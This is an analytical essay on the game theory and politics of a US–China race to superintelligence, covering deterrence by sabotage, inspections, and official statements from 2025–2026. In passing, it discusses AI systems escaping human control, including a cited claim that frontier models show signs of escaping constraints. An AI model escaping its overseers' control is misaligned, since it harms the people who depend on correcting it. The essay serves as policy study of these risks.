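Suppose the prize adds 100 to the winner's payoff, deployment subtracts 10, and a disaster subtracts 200 from each power's payoff. If the system has an even chance of being safe, going first is worth 50 − 100 − 10, or −60, and going second is worth −100. Each power would rather go first than second, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". If a disaster would subtract 1,000, the payoffs fall to −460 and −500, but going first is still better by 40.

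This argument depends on each power believing that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. A worse disaster does deter a power that thinks its rival might hold back too, because its own restraint might then prevent one. Suppose that if neither deploys, nothing happens and both get zero. If a disaster means a loss of 200, going first is better only if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to deploy anyway. If the loss is 1,000, the rival would have to be more than 92 per cent likely to do so.

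Tan contrasts this result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the powers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. In Tan's model, the powers are already racing and each assumes its rival will continue. A government that believed the race was already unstoppable would therefore behave as Tan predicts, which would help make the race unstoppable.

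Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and cannot retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a power that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Even if a power could not retaliate after losing, it would have less reason to race if it expected a share of the prize. In the numerical example, a power that expected 40 per cent of the prize for coming second would gain nothing by going first. Tan proposes a treaty to share the prize, but a winner with nothing to fear from the loser could refuse to share it.

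If a power trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, greater fear of a disaster can even make it race harder. Suppose it gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 per cent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 200, going first is better by 90 instead of 40. Of that 90, 40 comes from the belief that going first makes a disaster less likely, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the loss is 1,000, the premium rises to 200. Both powers could reason this way, although at least one would be wrong about whose system is safer.

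### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing to work on safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win. But a winner that raced, unlike one that paused, has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. A state's restraint can therefore reduce the chance of a disaster, which it cannot do in Tan's basic model.

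The outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe win. The formulas give these results for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty.

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
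| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

Over the wide middle range, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. With the higher level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A sprint is then less likely to decide who wins, so governments have less reason to risk one.

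Confidence about who is ahead can make the leader careful and the follower reckless. Suppose technological uncertainty is low and the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides paused. The leader would pause whatever the follower did once the harm from losing control exceeded about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, because it could probably win safely. The follower would keep racing against a leader that had paused until that harm exceeded about 3.6 times the value of a safe win.

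In this model, one of the two states still wins eventually after a pause, so the results apply better to the choice between careful and careless development than to a permanent ban. The states also play only once, so neither can punish the other later. All their restraint comes from fear of an accident and could therefore survive a last period. A government that was sure it could control its AI would not fear an accident with its own system.

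### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman examine what else would follow from the beliefs that could lead the United States to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would let its first owner disarm a nuclear power, and rival governments understood this, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A limited war could seem less dangerous to China than a permanent loss of security.

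They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing depends on the assumption that it does. The United States might keep the project secret, but its size would make that very hard. Or China might believe that it could win the race itself, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

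The same reasoning applies inside the winning country. A system able to overpower any other army could also overpower its maker's army if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the people in charge of it could use it to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to race. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as a stag hunt.

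The argument is strongest if both governments hold the same beliefs. If only the leader thought superintelligence would be decisive, it could race without provoking an attack, at least until the follower changed its mind. The argument also requires that the follower be able to stop the project at a risk it would accept. A leader that felt safe from attack and sure of controlling its AI would face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

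### What a follower could do

A follower's main possible responses to a leader's growing advantage would be to catch up, enlarge its nuclear forces, sabotage the leader's AI, attack, or bargain early. Its choice would depend on which parts of the leader's case it believed.

Trying to catch up makes sense if the follower expects technology to keep spreading. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives this as one reason China might not attack American AI projects. If China could stay close behind, perhaps by stealing models, the United States would never get far enough ahead to dominate it. But China has much less computing power, so it might fall behind even with the same models. Russia cannot compete this way, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to use sabotage.

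A follower that doubted it could keep up in AI might build more nuclear weapons and submarines. This would make sense if it thought AI could threaten its present forces but not larger or better hidden ones. It would not have to match the leader's AI or attack its data centres, so restraint in the AI race could continue. But the new forces would take years to build, and the leader might see them as preparation for war.

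Sabotage would appeal to a follower that expected to lose the race and thought it could still delay the leader. It would have to act early, since in RAND's simulations even strong economic restrictions rarely stopped an intelligence explosion once the leader was well ahead. Delaney lists possible measures ranging from cyberattacks and unattributed damage to cables or power connections to the assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme measures.

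An open attack requires much stronger beliefs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it. Strikes might also fail to stop the leader's programme, and a government might hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

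Belief in such an explosion could therefore matter more than the size of the existing gap. A follower one year behind might tolerate a stable gap for decades, but if it expected the gap to grow too wide to close, it would face Powell's commitment problem and might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise.

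### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the follower's fear to prevent a race. They propose that each power threaten to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that this standoff already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and spies or hackers could still get in.

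Sabotage would have to come before the leader won, unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows the attack. It therefore avoids the central difficulty of a last period, that nobody can punish the winner. The leader would hold back because it expected its own attempt to fail. In the running example, a leader otherwise certain to win would have to think that sabotage had about an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If the leader had only an even chance of winning without sabotage, 60 per cent would be enough.

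Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to agree on an escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. The ladder runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres or power plants. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and avoiding fortifications that might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

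Much of the criticism concerns whether a follower would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI development has no obvious equivalent. Delaney adds that a leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

According to David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds AI smarter than people. Abecassis warns that once AI took over AI research, the remaining progress might take only days or weeks.

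In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose a red line at fully automated AI research, when a huge number of AI systems design their successors. They note that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test exactly how destructive it would have to be.

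That comparison only partly answers the objection. The automation of research is gradual, unlike an attack that shuts down a power grid on a particular day. METR estimated, for example, that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but there was no obvious day on which a rival should have acted. An agreed limit on something measurable, such as computing power, might be easier to enforce, but it would require inspections.

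Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different objection. They argue that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the running example, a failed attempt also ends cooperation that would otherwise have continued. That gives a leader a reason to hold back if it values the cooperation, but not if it expected little from its rival anyway.

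Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it also refused inspections, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. They add that a race for superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other with or without their proposal, so critics should compare the proposal with an unregulated race rather than with peace.

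Better security could keep a lead from leaking away, but it could also make the standoff more dangerous by removing the follower's safer ways of responding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a follower could rely only on the threat of missile strikes. It would then have to choose between accepting the leader's win and starting a war, and the leader might doubt that it would choose war.

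Delaney divides the prediction that sabotage would slow an American bid for superintelligence into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the prediction about a 25 per cent chance of being right. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that sabotage could fail as a deterrent at several points even if the follower were right to be afraid.

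### When an expected end favours an early agreement

An approaching last period can make an agreement more attractive if neither power knows who would win. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, but racing has a one-in-five chance of destroying it. Each would get 40 on average from racing, so both would prefer to split the prize and get 50.

Now suppose one power's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. It can expect 72 from the race, and its rival only 8. The leader would reject an equal split, but a deal that gave it 80 and the follower 20 would still leave both better off. If the follower had to wait for its 20 until the leader had won, however, it would have to trust a promise nobody could enforce. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before a clear leader emerges.

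The leader could try to bind itself in advance. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to create a replacement without this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI had the rule and that no other system lacked it.

If an agreement kept both powers from winning, they would go on dealing with each other, and neither would have to rely on a winner's promises. The agreement's value would depend on how well it prevented cheating. In the table of the rival's chances, lowering the danger from 10 to 1 per cent a round raises the value of cooperation from 15.8 to 27.5. If racing would remove the danger, the highest chance of success at which restraint still holds then rises from 2 to 17 per cent. Inspections that cut the danger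 only to 5 per cent would raise that limit to 8 per cent, so even imperfect inspections could help considerably.

The powers would need to set up inspections while both were still far from a decisive advantage. Tan argues that reliable monitoring at first reduces the pressure to rush, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind has time to work on safety. Near the end of the race, a follower that learned through monitoring that its rival was about to win might panic and deploy its own AI before it was safe.

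Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links to the wider economy. Arms control has tended to work under those conditions. But the companies building the most advanced AI also sell it to the public, and they build it partly for its commercial uses. Inspectors might have to look inside data centres to learn what each one was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day examine the code on site and report only whether a facility was creating a dangerous new model, without revealing its other secrets.

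The threat of sabotage might persuade a leader to accept such inspections. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. If China kept racing while sabotaging American AI, the United States would probably see a bid for dominance and escalate.

A leader that expected to be safe from sabotage soon would have little reason to negotiate, since it could get better terms by waiting. The follower would therefore need to recognise the danger while it could still act. A government that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would be unlikely to start a war over it, but would also see no need to bargain. If it changed its mind only after the leader had secured its data centres, it might have little left to offer or threaten.

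## What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, but he has not explained how long the victory would last or what the other side would lose. Xi Jinping says that people must keep control of the technology, and he has given little public sign of whether he fears an American breakthrough. Outsiders have to infer what each government expects from its statements, spending and actions, and most of this evidence fits more than one belief.

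### How to read the evidence

Speeches are hard to interpret because a politician speaks to several audiences at once. Hagstrom (2026) reports in *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* that Trump argues the United States must not lose the AI race to China and that opposition to data centres only benefits Beijing. He might say this because he thinks a defeat would be permanent, or only because he wants the data centres built.

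A strategy document is more deliberate than a speech, though a government may write one to justify a policy it has already chosen. Spending and export rules are better evidence of what a government believes because they cost money. A ban on chip sales, for example, deprives a country's own companies of revenue. Military preparations could reveal even more, but governments hide them and most have several purposes. China's nuclear build-up would make sense if Beijing feared that AI would help the United States disarm China, but also if Beijing wanted a larger deterrent.

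An action that would be odd for a government expecting a permanent win is stronger evidence of what it believes than words almost any government would use. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that a government expects such a win. If a government with that belief would talk about winning the race 90 per cent of the time, and one without it 70 per cent of the time, hearing such talk should raise the observer's estimate only to about 24 per cent. If a government with the belief would sell advanced chips to its rival 20 per cent of the time, and one without it 80 per cent of the time, seeing a sale should lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

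"Winning" also has several meanings. A government may want its companies to sell the most AI, or its armed forces to stay ahead for another decade, and the rivalry would continue in either case. The pursuit of winning creates a last period for restraint only if the government thinks the loser could never recover.

### American strategy documents

The most explicit official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. As Rendall and colleagues recount, the commission recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its members evidently thought AGI could matter as much as the atomic bomb. They could have thought so without expecting a permanent win, since the original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years. The commission cannot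 fund such a programme or order anyone to start it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, carries more weight because it sets out policy for federal agencies. It describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could hold all these advantages for years and then lose them. The administration also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, a domestic aim it might have pursued without a rival.

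*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper from January 2026, comes closest to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Historians call the period when industrialising economies pulled away from the others the Great Divergence. The paper considers whether AI might cause a second one and notes that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months. It leaves the question open, describes AI's future impact as uncertain and focuses on what economists can measure now.

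The same paper says the administration is "establishing global dominance through technology exports". This fits poorly with an aim of permanently outgrowing the rest of the world, because in Davidson's argument the leader has to stop its technology from spreading. Exports make more sense if the aim is for other countries to depend on American products. The historical comparison doesn't imply a permanent lead either, since Japan and China later closed much of the gap.

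### What Trump has said

Trump's statements are more dramatic. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. He said in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would reject a "globalist" plot to control AI, according to the French report *Donald Trump dénonce les tentatives de contrôle de l'IA*.

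On 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, Trump told reporters why he opposed combining US and Chinese AI efforts: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to hoaxes. Trump treats the US lead as a reason to concede nothing, although a country sure of its advantage could have used some of it to slow down and work on safety.

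Three days later he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies the new name to all AI, including today's chatbots, while AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A president who wants to win at superintelligence is therefore not necessarily seeking a decisive strategic advantage. The first priority listed on the White House website changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI" but still links to the same page, as the menu on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) shows.

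The term had no settled official definition yet. The order gave regulators 60 days to write one, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a specific definition.

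Life.ru, a Russian news outlet, reports in *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) that on 4 December Trump called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win the technology race. Of all his remarks, this is the closest to a last-period belief, because it treats being first as decisive. But it leaves open whether the winner would gain control over a nuclear-armed rival or only a very large market.

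Trump's views have not always been so firm. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump’s Anti-Regulation Pitch Is Exactly What the AI Industry Wants to Hear* (2024) described his thinking on AGI as a "confused mishmash". In a podcast that June, he had called superintelligence "super-duper AI" and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) "scary" and "alarming". His record suggests that he cares a great deal about being ahead and thinks the United States is, but it is much less clear whether he expects that lead to last forever.

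### Disagreement within the American government

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the diplomacy with China on AI, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Quaggin's *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). In November he also wanted the two countries to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Someone who thought the contest was about to end for good would have less reason to manage it, although Bessent could also be trying to keep China calm in the meantime.

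Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports such talks but says that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. His objection concerns who makes the rules, so it would make sense whether or not he expected an American victory to last.

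Representative Brian Mast, who has influence over export controls as chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that AI could "create superpowers", and cast the United States as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks called the race economic, military and moral, and said the country must not lose it. Both were speaking at an event about export controls, so they had a policy to promote. Other legislators want to slow AI development. Some lawmakers and the heads of some of the largest technology companies had already agreed that AI was advancing too fast when Trump refused to slow it in September.

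### What company leaders believe

Company leaders have stated the case for a decisive lead more openly than the government has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow AI development by no more than the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A three-month lead would allow a total delay of about three months. He warned that if China got ahead, those projects would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-run drones.

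Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, says this argument is more asserted than demonstrated. He accepts that the United States has to keep developing AI, but asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other put AI into more factories and vehicles. A better model also wouldn't supply the minerals, components and trained units that drones need. Bauschard's sharpest criticism is that Amodei is inconsistent, because he warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that the same systems would obey Beijing.

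The last criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei also says that the Chinese projects would risk losing control, though he thinks they would be dangerous even if they kept it. But Bauschard is right that the essay moves quickly from a lead in AI models to military domination, skipping the steps where an attempt at domination would be most likely to fail.

Amodei's company and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta both compete with Chinese developers, and Zuckerberg has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Some of these executives may sincerely believe what they say. Amodei's willingness to slow down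 at all would be odd if he cared only about sales.

The beliefs of AI company leaders matter because the government depends on them for information. Segal writes that the ability to build advanced models, and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, lie mainly in private companies. A president who wanted to know whether a decisive system was close would therefore have to ask people who profit from building it. Many of the companies' leaders expect superintelligence in three to five years if current trends hold, while other researchers are more sceptical.

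The companies don't always do what the government wants, either. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk even while its model was supporting American military operations in Iran. A government planning to use AI to defeat a rival permanently would need a more reliable partner, or its own programme.

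### American money and chips

The United States has not built the government programme that the commission recommended. According to Segal, Washington invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. This is only moderate evidence that Washington doesn't believe in permanent victory, since the comparison leaves out military spending and officials might expect private companies to win the race for them.

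Chip exports are better evidence of what Washington believes. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls and, under certain conditions, allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. If the government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything, it would have a strong reason not to let China buy the main thing it lacked. It might still allow the sales if it thought they would discourage China from making its own chips, or that the revenue would help American companies more than the chips helped Chinese ones.

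Washington then reversed course, tightening its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Tighter controls could mean that it expects a decisive race, but they could also mean that it expects a long competition in which each side wants to stay ahead, or a negotiation in which each wants something to trade. The reversals suggest that officials disagree and that no single view fully determines policy.

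| Belief | Evidence in Washington | Who has expressed it | Can they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win would be permanent | Unknown | Trump says the winner "wins", but not for how long | Trump commands the armed forces and can change export rules |
| The win is near | Unknown | The commission wanted a crash programme; company leaders give dates | The commission can only advise; companies can build faster |
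| The United States is likely to get there first | Documented | Trump says so; Bessent and Banks fear that China could overtake | Trump can refuse to slow down; Banks can propose laws |
| A lead would bring control over the loser | Unknown | Mast says AI can create superpowers, but not how | Mast can influence export controls |
| The winner would keep control of its AI | Disputed | Trump dismisses the danger; Bessent wants to manage it | Trump can overrule Bessent |
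| China believes these things too | Unknown | Mast and Banks treat China as a determined rival in the race | They can press for tougher policy |

### What China's plans stress

China's official plans put more weight on using AI widely than on building the most powerful system first. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent nationwide by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets suggest that Beijing expects AI to strengthen its economy over many years, though it could also be pursuing AGI.

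*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, examines in four ways whether China is pursuing AGI and finds a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities. But unlike in Silicon Valley, it is not the guiding aim of the AI community in China, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

Rendall and colleagues are more confident that China has not joined a race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

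Public silence alone would be weak support for this view, since the Soviet Union said little about its bomb even after testing it. Beijing has let Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which is stronger evidence. If Beijing hoped to win for good by reaching superintelligence first, it would be giving its rival free access to its progress.

On the other side, Segal describes a decade-long Chinese policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. The policy shows that Beijing expects AI to matter in war, but not that it expects AI to end the rivalry, because a country preparing for a long contest would want the same policy.

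### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

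These draft rules slightly weaken the argument that China lacks the export controls expected in an arms race. However, they exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and they would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Chinese AI could therefore still spread by its easiest route, which a government seeking a permanent monopoly would probably have closed first. The draft looks more like an attempt to gain bargaining power and some influence over where Chinese technology goes. Removing the open-source exemption from the final rules would be a much clearer sign that Beijing had come to see a lead in AI as something to hoard.

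### Chinese fears about AI

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

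The essay shows that the party allows serious discussion of an intelligence explosion, so at least some people near the top do not dismiss the idea as science fiction. But an essay in a party journal does not commit anyone to a policy. Taking the idea seriously could encourage restraint, since a government that fears an accident has its own reason to go slowly. It could also make a government worry about who will have an intelligence explosion first.

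Other Chinese writers doubt that AI will be so powerful. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, responded to Trump's new name for AI by arguing that several paradoxes limit its economic value. One is that enormous investment has produced few gains in efficiency outside the technology industry, especially in America. Another, named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that people know more than they can put into words, so a model that learns from explicit information misses much of what workers do.

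If Jiang is right, no country will soon outgrow its rivals by using AI, and Beijing has time to respond. If Xi agreed, he would have little reason to consider sabotage. But nothing links Jiang's article to a decision by the leadership, and one scholar's doubts are weak evidence of Beijing's policy.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether China's leaders fear an American breakthrough. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. This forecast is plausible, but like Delaney's estimate of how likely China is to fear American superintelligence, it comes from outsiders and is not evidence that anyone in Beijing has that fear.

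China's military behaviour does not suggest immediate alarm. American researchers estimate that it still keeps most of its nuclear warheads in storage and most of its missile submarines in port. A government that expected AI to make a disarming strike possible within a year or two would have good reason to disperse those forces. Such a government might be slow to do so if only a few officials held the belief, or if, like Stalin in 1945, it did not want to show fear.

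Some American proposals could give Beijing reasons to worry. CNAS, which has no authority over policy, recommends that American officials rehearse how they could halt a Chinese AGI project and when they would do so. It also wants them to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, but a Chinese official who read only the recommendations might conclude that CNAS believes it would.

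| Belief | Evidence in Beijing | Who has expressed it | Can they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win would be permanent | Unknown | Xi's public remarks do not settle it | Xi leads the party, the state and the armed forces |
| The win is near | Disputed | AGI is rising on the official agenda; Jiang doubts AI's usefulness | Officials can redirect funds; Jiang can only persuade |
| One power is likely to get there first | Unknown | Official plans stress wide use rather than being first | Planners can change their targets |
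| A lead would bring control over the loser | Unknown | American analysts attribute this fear to Beijing | They have no say in Chinese policy |
| The winner would keep control of its AI | Disputed | The *Qiushi* essay doubts it; Xi insists that people must keep control | Xi can order stricter rules |
| The United States believes these things too | Unknown | Trump's claims are public, but Beijing may not take them literally | Xi can negotiate, race or prepare for conflict |

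### What the two leaders have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Both governments followed up on this modest agreement. By 21 September, their negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks, in exchanges that Chinese state media called candid, in-depth and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

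During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and, according to Stan, both leaders had agreed to the term. But the Chinese State Council's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's short announcement, *Urgent* (2026), also calls the technology AI. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice of words and "attaches importance" to it. Apart from the name, the two governments' texts are the same in substance.

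At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments keep to this, it would rule out an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. Neither can easily check whether the other is complying, but each has reason to comply anyway, because an automated launch caused by a false alarm would be a disaster for the country that fired first.

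In Shenzhen the two leaders still differed publicly on AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for joint work on security risks and human control. One would expect Xi's position either from a country that is behind in AI and wants to slow its rival, or from a government that believes the warnings in *Qiushi*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

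Despite Trump's slogans, these agreements look like those of governments that expect to keep dealing with each other. He agreed to a dialogue in the same week he said a country in the lead should not open up to its rival. The two countries have also made commercial promises that run for years. China, for example, agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A fourth meeting between the leaders is due in Miami in December.

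Judging by their public statements, Washington and Beijing have agreed to nothing that limits how fast either can develop AI, how much computing power it can use or what it can keep secret. A government that was ahead and secretly expected to win permanently within two years could have made the same promises, and a frightened government that was behind could have made them to gain time. The agreements are therefore only weak evidence against either government believing that a decisive advantage is very close.

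The incident channel could still matter if one government misread the other. Beijing might take Trump's claim that the winner takes all as a plan, even if he meant it as a sales pitch. It might also suspect sabotage after an unexplained failure in a Chinese data centre, even if the failure was an accident. In either case, a trusted official to call would help. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
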